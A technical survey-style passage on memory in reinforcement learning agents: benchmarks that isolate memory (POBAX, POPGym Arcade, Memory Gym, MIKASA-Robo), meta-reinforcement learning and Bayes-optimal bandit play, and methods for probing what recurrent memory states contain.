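Tao and colleagues call a task memory-improvable if agents that observe more of the environment state score higher than otherwise similar agents that observe less. If observing extra information directly doesn't raise the score, there is little reason to expect that remembering it would. Their benchmark, POBAX, includes only tasks where they found this difference in scores.

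One example is Battleship, in which the agent fires at grid cells until it has hit every part of several ships.

| Version | What the agent observes | What its score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Least observable | Whether the last shot hit | What an agent can achieve without memory |
| Perfect memory | All earlier hits and misses, marked on the grid | What an agent with a good memory should achieve |
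| Fully observable | The ships as well | An upper limit that is usually out of reach |

Memory can close the gap between the first two rows but not the gap between the last two, because no earlier observation showed where the ships were. In the 10 × 10 version in POBAX, the ships cover 14 cells, and the agent loses 1 point per shot and gains 100 for finishing. An agent that could see the ships would need 14 shots and score 86. An agent firing at random without repeats would take about 94 shots on average and score about 6. Tao and colleagues therefore set the target with a programmed policy that uses the belief state, rather than at 86.

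This version also reduces the need for memory by preventing the agent from firing at the same cell twice. An agent without memory can still fire next to a hit it has just made, because it observes its last shot and the result. Memory helps mainly by letting the agent infer the ships' positions from the whole pattern of hits and misses.

The other POBAX tasks include a T-maze, mazes with episodes of up to 4,000 steps, and a version of the survival game Crafter that hides the player's inventory. Tao and colleagues tested three memory agents, two recurrent and one transformer-based, with 30 training runs each. All three scored higher than the memoryless agent and lower than the agent with more information.

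### When agents with less information score higher

Many earlier studies compared memory designs on masked control tasks, in which an agent moves a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker, while the environment hides either the positions or the velocities of its joints. Tao and colleagues found that in most of these tasks, including the position-only versions of Ant and Walker, recurrent agents with partial observations beat memoryless agents that received the full state, even though the memoryless agents saw both positions and velocities.

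The full state already contains everything relevant to the agent's choice, so the recurrent agents can't have outperformed the others by remembering information the others lacked. Their networks must have had another advantage, such as being easier to train for this kind of control. A recurrent agent's high score in an older study of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about memory, unless the study also tested the same network with the full state. Half of the tasks also need very little memory, because an agent that sees positions can work out velocities from the last few observations.

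POBAX keeps the velocity-only versions of Walker and HalfCheetah, where extra information did raise the score. In these tasks and in RockSample, the task with the rover, the agent with the full state had a recurrent network, because this learned better, while the agent that set the lower limit had a feedforward one. The difference between their scores therefore reflects the type of network as well as the information. Comparing two recurrent agents, one with the full state and one without, avoids this problem, and the agent with the full state still scored higher.

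Training settings can also change the results. In velocity-only Walker, scores rose as Tao and colleagues widened the network from 32 to 64 to 256 units. In one maze, agents generally did better when they collected the same total amount of experience from 256 copies of the environment at once instead of 64. Such differences might explain why the results in *POPGym* (2023), an earlier benchmark, suggested that memory doesn't help in Battleship, while Tao and colleagues found that it does. They attribute such discrepancies to how researchers tune and test their agents.

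### The same game with and without a full view

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) make a more systematic comparison in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. They built ten games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version. Both versions have the same rules, five actions and image size, so the same network can play either. With three difficulty levels and two image sizes, there are 120 environments in total.

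In Navigator, the agent moves a cursor around a board to find a treasure while avoiding explosives. One version always shows the treasure and explosives, and the other shows them only at the first step. An agent that remembered every observation and action could reconstruct the full view, so the best possible score should be the same in both versions.

Wang and colleagues define two measures. Let J be an agent's average return:

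observability gap = J(memory, full view) − J(memory, partial view)

memory bias = J(memory, full view) − J(no memory, full view)

The gap measures how much an agent loses when it has to remember information instead of seeing it. The bias measures how adding memory changes the score when there is nothing to remember, for instance by making the network harder to train. Rearranging gives

J(memory, partial view) = J(no memory, full view) + memory bias − observability gap

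These are some of the scores on the easy level of Navigator:

| Player | Full view | Partial view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| GRU | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Transformer | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Gated delta network, another linear recurrent design | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Network without memory | 0.88 | −0.20 | 1.08 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

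The LRU's memory raises the score with a partial view from −0.20 to 0.44. But the same network scores 0.91 with a full view, while the five people who played did equally well with either view. The gated delta network has the smallest gap between the two views of any trained agent, but only because it also plays badly with a full view. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the agent can play the game well with a full view.

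In one of the paper's main comparisons, the gated delta network and the minimal GRU earned almost the same return with a partial view, 0.469 and 0.471 averaged over all the games. The gated delta network's gap was 0.090 smaller than the minimal GRU's, and its bias was 0.091 more negative. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gated delta network is better at recovering the missing information but suffers more from other problems.

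However, the equation above shows that when two designs have equal returns with a partial view, the difference in their gaps must equal the difference in their biases. Both figures reflect the gated delta network's score being about 0.09 lower with a full view. The network might have a better memory and a separate weakness that lowers both scores, but a weakness that simply mattered more with a full view would produce the same numbers.

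Averages can also hide differences between games. Wang and colleagues report a negative average memory bias for all seven memory designs they tested. The LRU's average is negative only because of Tetris, where its bias averages −0.65, compared with about +0.02 in the other nine games. In Tetris, every agent with memory scored close to the minimum, and the network without memory did better.

Two other results show that the gap between full-view and partial-view scores doesn't always measure memory. On the hard level of Battleship, the LRU scored 0.60 with a partial view and 0.47 with a full one. Better memory can't explain this negative gap, so the partial view must have been easier to learn from. In Autoencode, where the player must repeat a sequence of cards in reverse, the trained agents scored about 0.25 with either view, whether or not they had memory. People scored 0.79 on the easy level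 with the cards in view and 0.28 without them. The game could therefore test memory, but only in agents that have learned to play it with the cards in view.

The two measures can still help a designer choose a network. In Battleship and MineSweeper, adding recurrent layers beyond a certain point tended to worsen the bias, while enlarging the memory state tended to reduce the gap.

### Which observations influence a choice

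Wang and colleagues also measured how much each earlier observation influences an agent's current estimates. Let Q_n(a) be the return that the agent expects from action a at step n. The gradient of Q_n(a) with respect to an earlier image o_t shows how much a small change in each pixel of that image would change the estimate. They add up the sizes of these effects over all pixels and actions, then divide by the total for all images in the episode:

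δ(t) = Σ_a ‖∇_{o_t} Q_n(a)‖₁ / Σ_i Σ_a ‖∇_{o_i} Q_n(a)‖₁

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute values. If an episode has three images with total effects of 1, 1 and 2, their shares are 25%, 25% and 50%.

Since episodes differ in length, the next step is to convert each time step to a position τ between 0 (the start of the episode) and 1 (the current step). The recall density at τ is the average share at that position over m episodes, where episode k has length n_k:

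recall density(τ) ≈ (1/m) Σ_k δ_k(⌊τ n_k⌋)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole step. A second version of the measure uses the actions' probabilities instead of their expected returns.

In a fully observable game, the expected return depends only on the current image and the action, so all the density should be at the end of the episode. Wang and colleagues found that images from the first two-thirds of the episode also had a substantial influence, in every game and for every memory design. They call this value smearing. It occurred even though their networks could bypass the memory through a direct connection from the current image to the policy. It also occurred with two other learning algorithms, and when they trained the agent to predict only its next reward.

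A high recall density for an old observation shows only that changing the observation slightly would change the agent's estimate, not that the agent needs the observation or uses it sensibly. Recall density measures shares rather than absolute amounts, so an old image can have a large share even when all the effects are small. Researchers need other methods, such as training a probe, to find out which facts about the task the memory state contains.

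### One corrupted observation

Wang and colleagues tested whether value smearing makes agents more robust, since spreading influence across many observations might make each one matter less. They recorded episodes played by trained agents, added noise to one image in each, and recomputed the agents' estimates at later steps. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one corrupted image could still change the LRU agent's preferred action 50 and 100 steps later.

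Noise might disrupt the layers that process images as well as the memory, so Wang and colleagues ran another test in which they shuffled the first few images of an episode without altering them. This still changed the later estimates and choices of LRU agents in Battleship and MineSweeper and of a transformer in CartPole.

Any memory that preserves information can also preserve an error, such as a misread sign in the T-maze. This persistence is a fault only when the old observation no longer matters, as in a fully observable game. The experiments replayed recorded episodes, so the agents never acted on their changed preferences. The results show that the preferred action can change, but not how much reward an agent would lose or whether it would recover.

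### Longer lists, larger maps and robot arms

Other benchmarks mostly differ in what agents have to remember. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) presents games that get harder for as long as the agent keeps succeeding. It also describes Memory Maze, a set of randomly generated three-dimensional mazes where the agent must find one requested object after another. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIKASA-Robo, which has 32 tasks for a simulated robot arm.

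| Benchmark | What the agent has to remember | For how long | What helps isolate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym | Cards, positions in games, quantities hidden by noise | Up to a whole episode | At least three difficulty levels; some fully observable versions, but with different observations |
| POBAX | Signs, the quality of rocks, earlier shots, locations, motion | From a few steps to a whole episode | Agents with more information |
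| POPGym Arcade | Cards, earlier shots, maps, moving objects | From a few steps to a whole episode | Matching fully observable games and networks without memory |
| Memory Gym, endless tasks | Lists of commands, an invisible path, the agent's own location | No fixed limit | Agents that see only a stack of recent images |
| Memory Maze | The layout of a maze and the objects in it | Episodes of fixed length | New mazes, so the weights can't store the layout |
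| MIKASA-Robo | Colours, shapes, positions, speeds, sequences | Episodes of 60 to 180 steps | A memoryless agent with complete information |

POPGym has 15 environments and 13 memory designs. Its observations are short lists of numbers instead of images, so many agents finish training in under two hours on one consumer graphics card. According to *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023), a GRU trained with PPO did best in POPGym's original comparison.

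Memory Maze tests whether an agent can use what it learned on the way to one object to find the next. An agent without memory can still find objects by wandering, so memory mainly makes the search faster. The Memory Maze paper notes that agents in DeepMind Lab, an older set of mazes, could exploit the sky drawn around the maze and so had less to remember.

Memory Gym's endless tasks avoid the upper limit of ordinary benchmarks, where two agents that both solve a task look equally good even if one could remember far more. In Endless Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees one command, such as a move to the next tile, and carries it out. It then sees a second command and has to carry out both in order, and so on until it makes a mistake. Pleines and colleagues compared a GRU with a Transformer-XL, which attends to a sliding window of stored activations:

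| Task | GRU | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Mortar Mayhem, commands carried out | 115 | 17 |
| Endless Mystery Path, tiles reached | 26 | 20 |
| Endless Searing Spotlights, coins collected | 23.9 | 6.7 |

Each figure averages five training runs. The GRU's figure in Mortar Mayhem comes from its best point in training. If the count includes repeated commands, the GRU's memory is less remarkable than it looks, because completing every list up to a length of 15 takes 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 commands. The transformer's count of 17 would mean it failed soon after completing a list of five.

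The ranking was reversed in the original version of Mortar Mayhem, which has a fixed list of ten commands. The transformer completed the whole list when it was also trained to reconstruct the images it saw, which gave it more to learn from, while the GRU averaged between 4.2 and 6.2 commands. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the endless version is easier to learn because it starts with a single command. An agent that improves early also gets practice with longer lists, so its score depends on how well it learns from this progression as well as how much it can remember. The transformer did better in the endless version when training also taught it to estimate the true state of the game, so lack of capacity isn't its only problem.

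MIKASA-Robo tests memory in tasks that also require physical control. In RememberColor, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps, then an empty table for five more. Three, five or nine cubes then appear, and the robot must pick the one with the original colour. Other tasks require it to follow a ball hidden under a mug, return an object to its starting place, or touch several colours in the order it saw them.

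As a control, Cherepanov and colleagues trained a memoryless agent with complete information, including the fact to be remembered, and it solved all 32 tasks. When agents had to use camera images, an LSTM did better than a memoryless network when there were three colours, but both had success rates near zero when there were five or nine. Picking a cube at random would succeed 20% of the time with five colours and 11% with nine, so these agents were failing at more than remembering the colour. The control can't identify the cause, because it both supplied the missing fact and replaced the images with exact measurements. A closer comparison would keep the images and add only the missing fact, which the software allows.

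Cherepanov and colleagues also tested four pretrained models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, after training them on 250 demonstrations of each task. These are the best results on four of the tasks:

| Task | Guessing | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the mug that hides the ball | 33% | 47% | OpenVLA |
| Remember one of three colours | 33% | 59% | OpenVLA |
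| Remember one of five colours | 20% | 22% | π0 |
| Remember one of nine colours | 11% | 15% | π0 |

OpenVLA did best on the two easier tasks even though it receives no earlier observations. It did so when planning eight actions at a time. When it planned only four, its success rates fell to 12% for the mugs and 21% for three colours. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that longer plans let the robot keep acting on a cue that has disappeared, because it chose its movements while the cue was in view. In the mug task, the ball is visible for the first five steps, so the arm could already be moving towards the right place when the mugs cover the ball, much as Hunter's rats kept their bodies turned towards the lit box. This explanation fits the colour task less well, because if the robot makes a new plan every eight steps, the first plan ends before the cubes appear and the second starts after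 the original colour has gone.

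## Meta-reinforcement learning: memory that does the learning

An agent sometimes has to learn a task's rules within the episode, as when it plays unfamiliar slot machines. Its weights are fixed during the episode, so it has to store what it learns in its memory state. Meta-reinforcement learning prepares an agent for this by training it on many related tasks.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard set-up in the same month. Both built on 2001 work by Hochreiter and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network on many prediction problems and gave it the correct answer for each step one step late. An agent that learns from reward isn't given correct answers, so the 2016 designs feed in its last action and the reward that followed.

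### Two nested loops

The designer first chooses a distribution of tasks, such as mazes with random layouts. The agent gets several attempts at each task before it moves on to another. The two 2016 papers use the words "trial" and "episode" in opposite senses, but if all the attempts at one task count as a single episode, the memory state resets at the start of each episode as usual. Training then runs as follows:

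1. Draw a task at random and set the memory state to its blank starting value.
2. Give the network the current observation, its last action and the last reward. (Duan and colleagues add a flag that marks the end of an attempt.)
3. Update the memory state, choose an action, and collect the next reward and observation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attempts run out. When one attempt ends, restart the environment but keep the task and the memory state.
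5. After a batch of tasks, adjust the weights to raise the total reward per task, and return to step 1.

Steps 2 to 4 form the inner loop, in which only the memory state changes. The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights slowly over thousands of tasks. After training, the designer drops step 5 and tests the agent on new tasks with its weights frozen.

Because the agent never observes which task it has drawn, the whole setup is a POMDP in which the task is the unseen part of the environment state, as Duan and colleagues point out. The training objective sums reward over all attempts, so a poor first attempt can be worthwhile if it provides information for later ones.

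Duan and colleagues' maze agent partly learned to do this. It trained on small mazes, with two attempts at each to find a target that stayed in the same place. In new mazes, successful runs took 52 steps on average at the first attempt and 39 at the second. Further attempts, beyond the two used in training, took about 43. In some mazes the agent found the target on the first attempt, forgot the target's location, and searched again on the second.

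### What a bandit agent has to remember

The simplest tasks of this kind are bandits, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Suppose there are two arms, A and B, and that each pays 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise pays 0. For each new task, the program draws both probabilities independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After w wins and l losses on an arm, the estimated chance that its next pull wins is

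(w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same rule for a coin with an unknown bias. The estimate for an untried arm is 1/2. After three wins and one loss on arm A, the agent's estimate for A is 4/6.

To make the best use of this experience, the agent must keep four counts in its memory state, the wins and losses on each arm, which are now (3, 1, 0, 0). The order of the results doesn't matter. The estimates alone would not be enough, because an arm with one win and no losses also has an estimate of 2/3, but a further loss would lower it to 2/4, rather than the 4/7 for an arm with three wins and one loss.

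With one pull left, the agent should choose A. With many pulls left, it also has to consider what it could learn from B. If A's true probability is p, there is a 1 − p chance that B's is higher. Since p averages 4/6, B has a one-in-three chance of being the better arm. If B is better, an agent that finds out early can benefit for the rest of the game.

The Gittins index, which dates from 1979, puts a number on this. It scores each arm by its expected payout plus an allowance for what the agent might learn by pulling it. If the game has the same chance of ending after every pull, the best policy is to pull the arm with the higher index:

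| Expected number of pulls left | Index of A | Index of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | A |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.70 | A |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.87 | B |

The counts are the same in all three rows, so they alone don't determine the choice. In a game of fixed length, the agent also needs to know how many pulls remain. Wang and colleagues gave their agent the number of the current pull as an input, so it didn't have to count.

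### How well trained agents play bandits

Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each. With its weights frozen after training, it lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, and somewhat more than the Gittins policy. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run may have done worse.

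Duan and colleagues used a GRU and varied the size of the problem. These are some of the average total rewards:

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² scored below the Gittins policy on the largest problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate that policy, it matched the policy's score. The network could therefore represent a strategy that good, but training it on reward had failed to produce one.

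A trained agent can also exploit regularities that general-purpose algorithms ignore. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, nine arms pay 1, one target arm pays 5, and an eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1. The eleventh arm's payout identifies the target. A payout of 0.3, for example, means that the third arm is the target. The agent has five pulls. If it starts with the eleventh arm, it earns 0.55 on average from that pull and 5 from each of the other four, for an average total of 20.55. If it tries the other arms one by one until it finds the target, it averages 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first, although that arm never pays more than the others.

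### Why full training leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour

A Bayes-optimal agent keeps a correct belief state over the possible tasks and always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward given that belief. Ortega and colleagues explain why training pushes the network towards the same behaviour, even though neither of the two loops includes an explicit instruction to calculate probabilities.

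Let θ stand for the task and P(θ) for how often training draws it. Training maximises the average return

Σ_θ P(θ) · (expected return of the policy in task θ)

The policy doesn't receive θ. After a history h, it must therefore choose in the same way in every task that could have produced h. Now collect all the training episodes that begin with h. The proportion of them that come from task θ is P(θ | h), the probability of that task given the history, because tasks that make h likely contribute more of these episodes. The average return after choosing action a is then

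Σ_θ P(θ | h) · (expected return after a in task θ)

The Bayes-optimal agent maximises the same quantity. In the bandit example, across the training tasks in which A has produced three wins and one loss, A's next pull wins two times in three. A network that adjusts its choices to the average outcome after this history will therefore act as if it had calculated 4/6.

The argument holds only if the network can represent the best policy and training finds it, which RL²'s training did not do with 50 arms and 500 pulls. Even then, the policy is optimal only for the mix of tasks in training. Suppose that in every training task one arm wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three wins and one loss on A make it 90% likely that A is the better arm, so the estimate for B is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30 instead of 0.50. Pulling B would teach the agent nothing that it couldn't learn by pulling A. An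 agent trained this way would have no reason to try B, and would do badly on arms with independent probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that training on linked arms lowered performance on independent ones, and that agents trained on independent arms could not exploit the link.

### Comparing a trained agent with the optimal one

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to calculate the optimal behaviour. In ten of these, an LSTM had to predict the next item in a random sequence, such as a toss of a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten networks per task, with episodes of 20 steps.

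They first compared the trained networks' behaviour with that of the optimal agents. For the prediction tasks, they measured how far the networks' probabilities were from the optimal ones. For the bandit tasks, they compared total reward, because several policies can be optimal. By both measures, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents, and networks with different starting weights converged on the same behaviour.

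Two agents can behave alike and still store different things, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memory states. They treated each agent as a machine whose internal state changes with each input. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation from the second machine's states into the first's keeps every later state and output in agreement. They trained a small network to do the translating, then measured how far each translated state was from the simulating machine's actual state and how much the outputs differed.

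The optimal agent simulated the trained networks very well, but when the networks simulated the optimal agent, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more than they need. The optimal agent reaches the same state, two heads and one tail, whether it sees heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads. A trained network may reach a different state after each sequence, and no fixed translation can map the optimal agent's single state to both. The network loses no reward for remembering the order as well as the counts.

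The comparison needs both kinds of error because, on the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that could be translated well into those of the optimal agent. This is probably for the same reason that frozen recurrent networks could pass memory tests.

### Training memory to predict

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tried to bring the memory state closer to the optimal belief by changing its training signal. A recurrent network compresses the history into a narrow layer, and other modules use that layer to predict the next observation and reward. Only the prediction errors train the recurrent network. A separate policy network takes the narrow layer as input and learns from reward. For comparison, they trained an RL² agent with layers of the same sizes but no prediction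 modules.

They used Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test on a wider range of tasks, including bandits whose payouts change, the Tiger problem, and a cart that has to find a hidden goal. On most of them, both designs achieved close to the optimal return, but the predictive agent's narrow layer was more similar to the optimal belief. In both designs, the larger recurrent layers behind the narrow layer were unlike the belief state.

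The return itself differed on two of the harder tasks: a Tiger problem with unreliable growls and a moving tiger, and a bandit with an informative arm, like Wang and colleagues'. On the bandit, the RL² agent learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't consistently use the information it gained. Wang and colleagues' agent had solved its version, but they had made the information easier to read by giving each possible payout its own input, which Kuo and colleagues did not do.

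Better representations also seemed to transfer better. Agents trained on a moving tiger with 70% accurate growls were then tested with 80% accurate growls. The predictive agent averaged −15.9, close to the best possible, and the RL² agent averaged −25.6. When Kuo and colleagues let reward train the recurrent part as well, the representations didn't consistently improve, which suggests that prediction provided most of the benefit.

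### What a transformer computes in a new maze

The inner loop can amount to a different learning algorithm from the one that trained the weights. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in a two-step task from neuroscience. One action usually leads to place X and the other to place Y, and only one of these places is likely to give a reward. Occasionally, the agent takes the first action but lands in Y and gets a reward. An agent that only repeats rewarded actions would then take the first action again. The trained agent tended to switch to the second, which is more likely to lead back to Y. Neuroscientists usually interpret this as planning with a model of the task, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge other explanations are possible.

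Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the inner workings of a network instead. They gave a small transformer a record of another agent's exploration of a new environment, followed by a current location, and trained it to output the best next move. The outer loop therefore used correct moves rather than reward as its training signal. The environments were 5 × 5 grids or branching mazes, and each new one had unfamiliar observations. In the grids, the transformer came close to the maximum return after the record had included the reward just once. It also took shortcuts through places missing from the record.

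Fang and Rajan then worked out which stored entries the transformer used, mainly by blocking its attention to some of them. An agent that planned a route would need the entries for places along the way, but blocking these made little difference. They also found no sign of the usual alternative, a learned estimate of future reward that could guide the agent from anywhere in the maze.

The evidence suggests that in the grids, the transformer combines neighbouring moves into a map, calculates the direction from its current location to the goal, and moves that way. In the branching mazes, it seems to mark the stored moves that lie on the path between the entrance and the reward. If it is on that path, it reads the next move from the marked entries. Otherwise, it heads back towards the entrance, which is usually correct because only 6 of the 127 locations in the test maze require a turn into a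 left or right branch.

In both cases, the transformer adds its own calculations to the stored entries before it has to act, so its memory contains partial answers as well as a record of events. Both methods depend on features of the training tasks. For example, heading straight for the goal works in an open grid but would often fail in one with walls.

### Learning new tasks in 2026

Researchers now often call this ability in-context reinforcement learning, especially when the memory is a transformer's context window. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the 2016 method to language models in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. The models had three attempts at each game, all kept in the context window, and received a reward for every success.

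They then tested the models on two games that were not in training: a maze with an unknown map and Mastermind, where the player must deduce a hidden sequence. The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a leading model when the paper appeared, and did much better than a model trained with standard reinforcement learning. Larger Qwen3 models benefited more. Mastermind and Wordle both give feedback on a series of guesses, so part of what transferred may be a way of using such feedback.

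*METTA* (2026) reports success rates up to about 40% higher than those of other methods on unfamiliar types of task in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. This advantage doesn't show that the agent can learn every new task.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharply performance can drop outside the training distribution. The researchers trained agents to control 10,000 variants of a simulated two-legged walker, always with a reward for walking forward. The agents adapted well to new bodies and could cope with closely related rewards, such as those for running. But agents trained by standard meta-reinforcement learning did not adapt to rewards for walking backward, crouching, or walking in a crouch.

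The Bayes-optimality argument suggests why. Every training task rewarded walking forward, so the objective was never uncertain, and the best policy could ignore evidence that it had changed. The agent almost never experienced a history in training where walking forward on a healthy body earned little, so training did little to determine how it should act after one.

Grigsby and colleagues' own system, MetaBFM, adds a second way to handle rewards. During training, the agent also practises maximising a wide variety of artificial rewards, each a weighted sum of learned features φ(s) of the situation s. In a new task, a separate calculation finds the weights z that best fit the rewards received so far,

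r ≈ φ(s) · z

and the policy then acts to maximise the reward that z describes. In this mode, the walker kept improving at the unfamiliar objectives for many attempts, although it had trained with only two per task. It was noticeably worse than standard meta-reinforcement learning at ordinary walking.

MetaBFM did about as well as standard meta-reinforcement learning on Meta-World's 45 training tasks, but it failed on the five held-out tasks in both modes. When the new objective was only to move the gripper to a hidden point, which requires familiar movements, the mode that calculates z improved with practice, while the standard mode stayed near chance. Adapting to a new reward for familiar behaviour therefore seems easier than learning a task that needs new skills. The distance between the new task and the training tasks also matters. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual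 Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported only small drops in performance when new tasks fell between the training tasks, for instance at an intermediate running speed, and larger drops when they went beyond the training range.

### What the reward input does

Reward determines how the weights change in the outer loop and is also an input to the network in the inner loop. Wang and colleagues tested this second role by removing the input while still training the weights on reward. Performance fell to chance on every bandit, because the agent had no other way to tell whether a pull had won.

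The agent needs this input as evidence about the task. A green or red light that reported each result would be just as useful, since the agent could keep the same four counts and make the same choices. The informative arm shows the difference between evidence and payoff. A payout of 0.3 is one of the lowest in the game, but the agent goes straight to the third arm after receiving it, because 0.3 identifies that arm in this task.

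A stored reward may also have little influence on what the agent does. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models a record of earlier attempts at coding and science tasks, with the reward for each. They had not trained the models to learn from such records. The record improved the models' performance, but by almost the same amount with the rewards reversed, randomised or left out. In a stricter test with fixed records, only 14 of 360 combinations of model and coding problem showed a benefit that depended on correct rewards. Scrambled attempts helped about as much as real ones. Improvement over several attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning from reward, unless the experimenter also tests the effect of changing the rewards.

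An agent that stores past rewards does not necessarily pursue reward. A bandit agent that sought a high reward input would return to the arm with the best rewards so far, but so would an agent that used a fixed rule to turn counts into choices. In the walker experiment, the standard agents did not switch to the new objectives when the reward input stopped favouring walking forward, which is evidence against the idea that they pursued whatever their reward input favoured. The evidence is not conclusive, because an agent that pursued reward might also have failed if it couldn't work out which movements would now be rewarded.

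## Finding out what a memory state contains

An agent's score can show that it used past information, but not what it stored. To find out, researchers record a network's activations and try to read particular facts from them.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that does this reading. To test whether a T-maze agent stores the sign, a researcher might run the trained agent for 1,000 episodes and record its memory state m halfway down each corridor, along with the side that the sign indicated. The usual probe is linear:

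P(sign pointed left) = σ(w · m + b)

The researcher fits w and b on 700 of the episodes and counts how often the probe is right on the other 300. If the data include several steps from each episode, all the steps from one episode must go on the same side of this split. Neighbouring memory states are often nearly identical, so dividing an episode could inflate the probe's score by testing it on near-copies of the states used to fit it.

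If the probe identifies the sign correctly in 95% of the new episodes, when guessing would be correct in half, the memory state contains information about the sign. The policy may still not use that information, and the network may keep it without having learned to do so from reward, as with the frozen recurrent networks.

A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the information is missing from the memory state. In the hand-built LSTM for Bakker's maze, the output gate stays shut along the corridor, so the output h_t is practically zero while the cell c_t holds the sign. A probe that reads only h_t would miss it. A probe can also fail because the encoding has changed. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examines whether a drone's LSTM loses information when something else briefly takes control. A probe trained on uninterrupted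 flights might do worse after an interruption only because the LSTM now encodes the same information differently, so the study also fits a separate probe to the interrupted flights.

### Baselines and control tasks

If the goal is on the left in 80% of episodes, a probe that always answers "left" is right 80% of the time. One correction measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the probe gains:

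recovery = (accuracy − share of the commonest answer) / (1 − share of the commonest answer)

A probe with 90% accuracy would then have a recovery of only 0.5.

The agent's current input may also reveal the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried to read a language model's decision from its activations before it began to reason, and found that classifiers given only the text could explain much of the apparent signal. In a maze with a wide corridor, the equivalent check would be to predict the sign from the agent's current position, in case the agent walks on the side that the sign indicated.

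A flexible probe can also learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in language models by giving each distinct word a random but fixed label. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe that learns them has presumably memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the method as a standard check, and treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

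*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. One of its probes scored 74% on the control task, less than 20 percentage points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would rank this probe worst in the comparison, but another test had ranked it best. A network's activations normally identify the word it is reading, so they can help a probe learn labels that depend on the word, even random ones.

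A probe trained on memory states may be detecting how much time has passed instead of the property it was trained to predict. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's reasoning would recover a correct answer if copied into another run. Earlier states did so more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 of the main probes did better than their shuffled counterparts.

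### What training keeps and what it discards

A probe tests for one fact at a time. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how much information memory states share with the whole belief state. This quantity, called mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They trained Q-networks with five kinds of recurrent cell and estimated the mutual information repeatedly during training.

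A T-maze with a corridor of length 50 has 102 environment states before the end of an episode, because the agent can be in any of 51 cells and the goal can be on either side. The best policy visits these states equally often, and the history always determines which one the agent is in, so the maximum mutual information between the memory state and the environment state is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Networks with more mutual information also tended to get higher returns (the correlation was 0.82), and none reached the maximum return with less than 5 bits.

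This total doesn't show whether a network has stored the sign, which accounts for only 1 bit. The agent's position accounts for the other 5.67 bits, so a network that stored only the position could still exceed 5 bits. The policy doesn't need the exact position, but these networks learned to predict returns, and with a discount factor of 0.98, the expected return depends on the distance to the reward.

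Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables irrelevant to the task. Each drifted at random, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step. During training, the memory states shared more and more information with the belief about the maze and less and less with the belief about the extra variables. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. The same happened in a task where an agent climbs a mountain with only noisy readings of its altitude.

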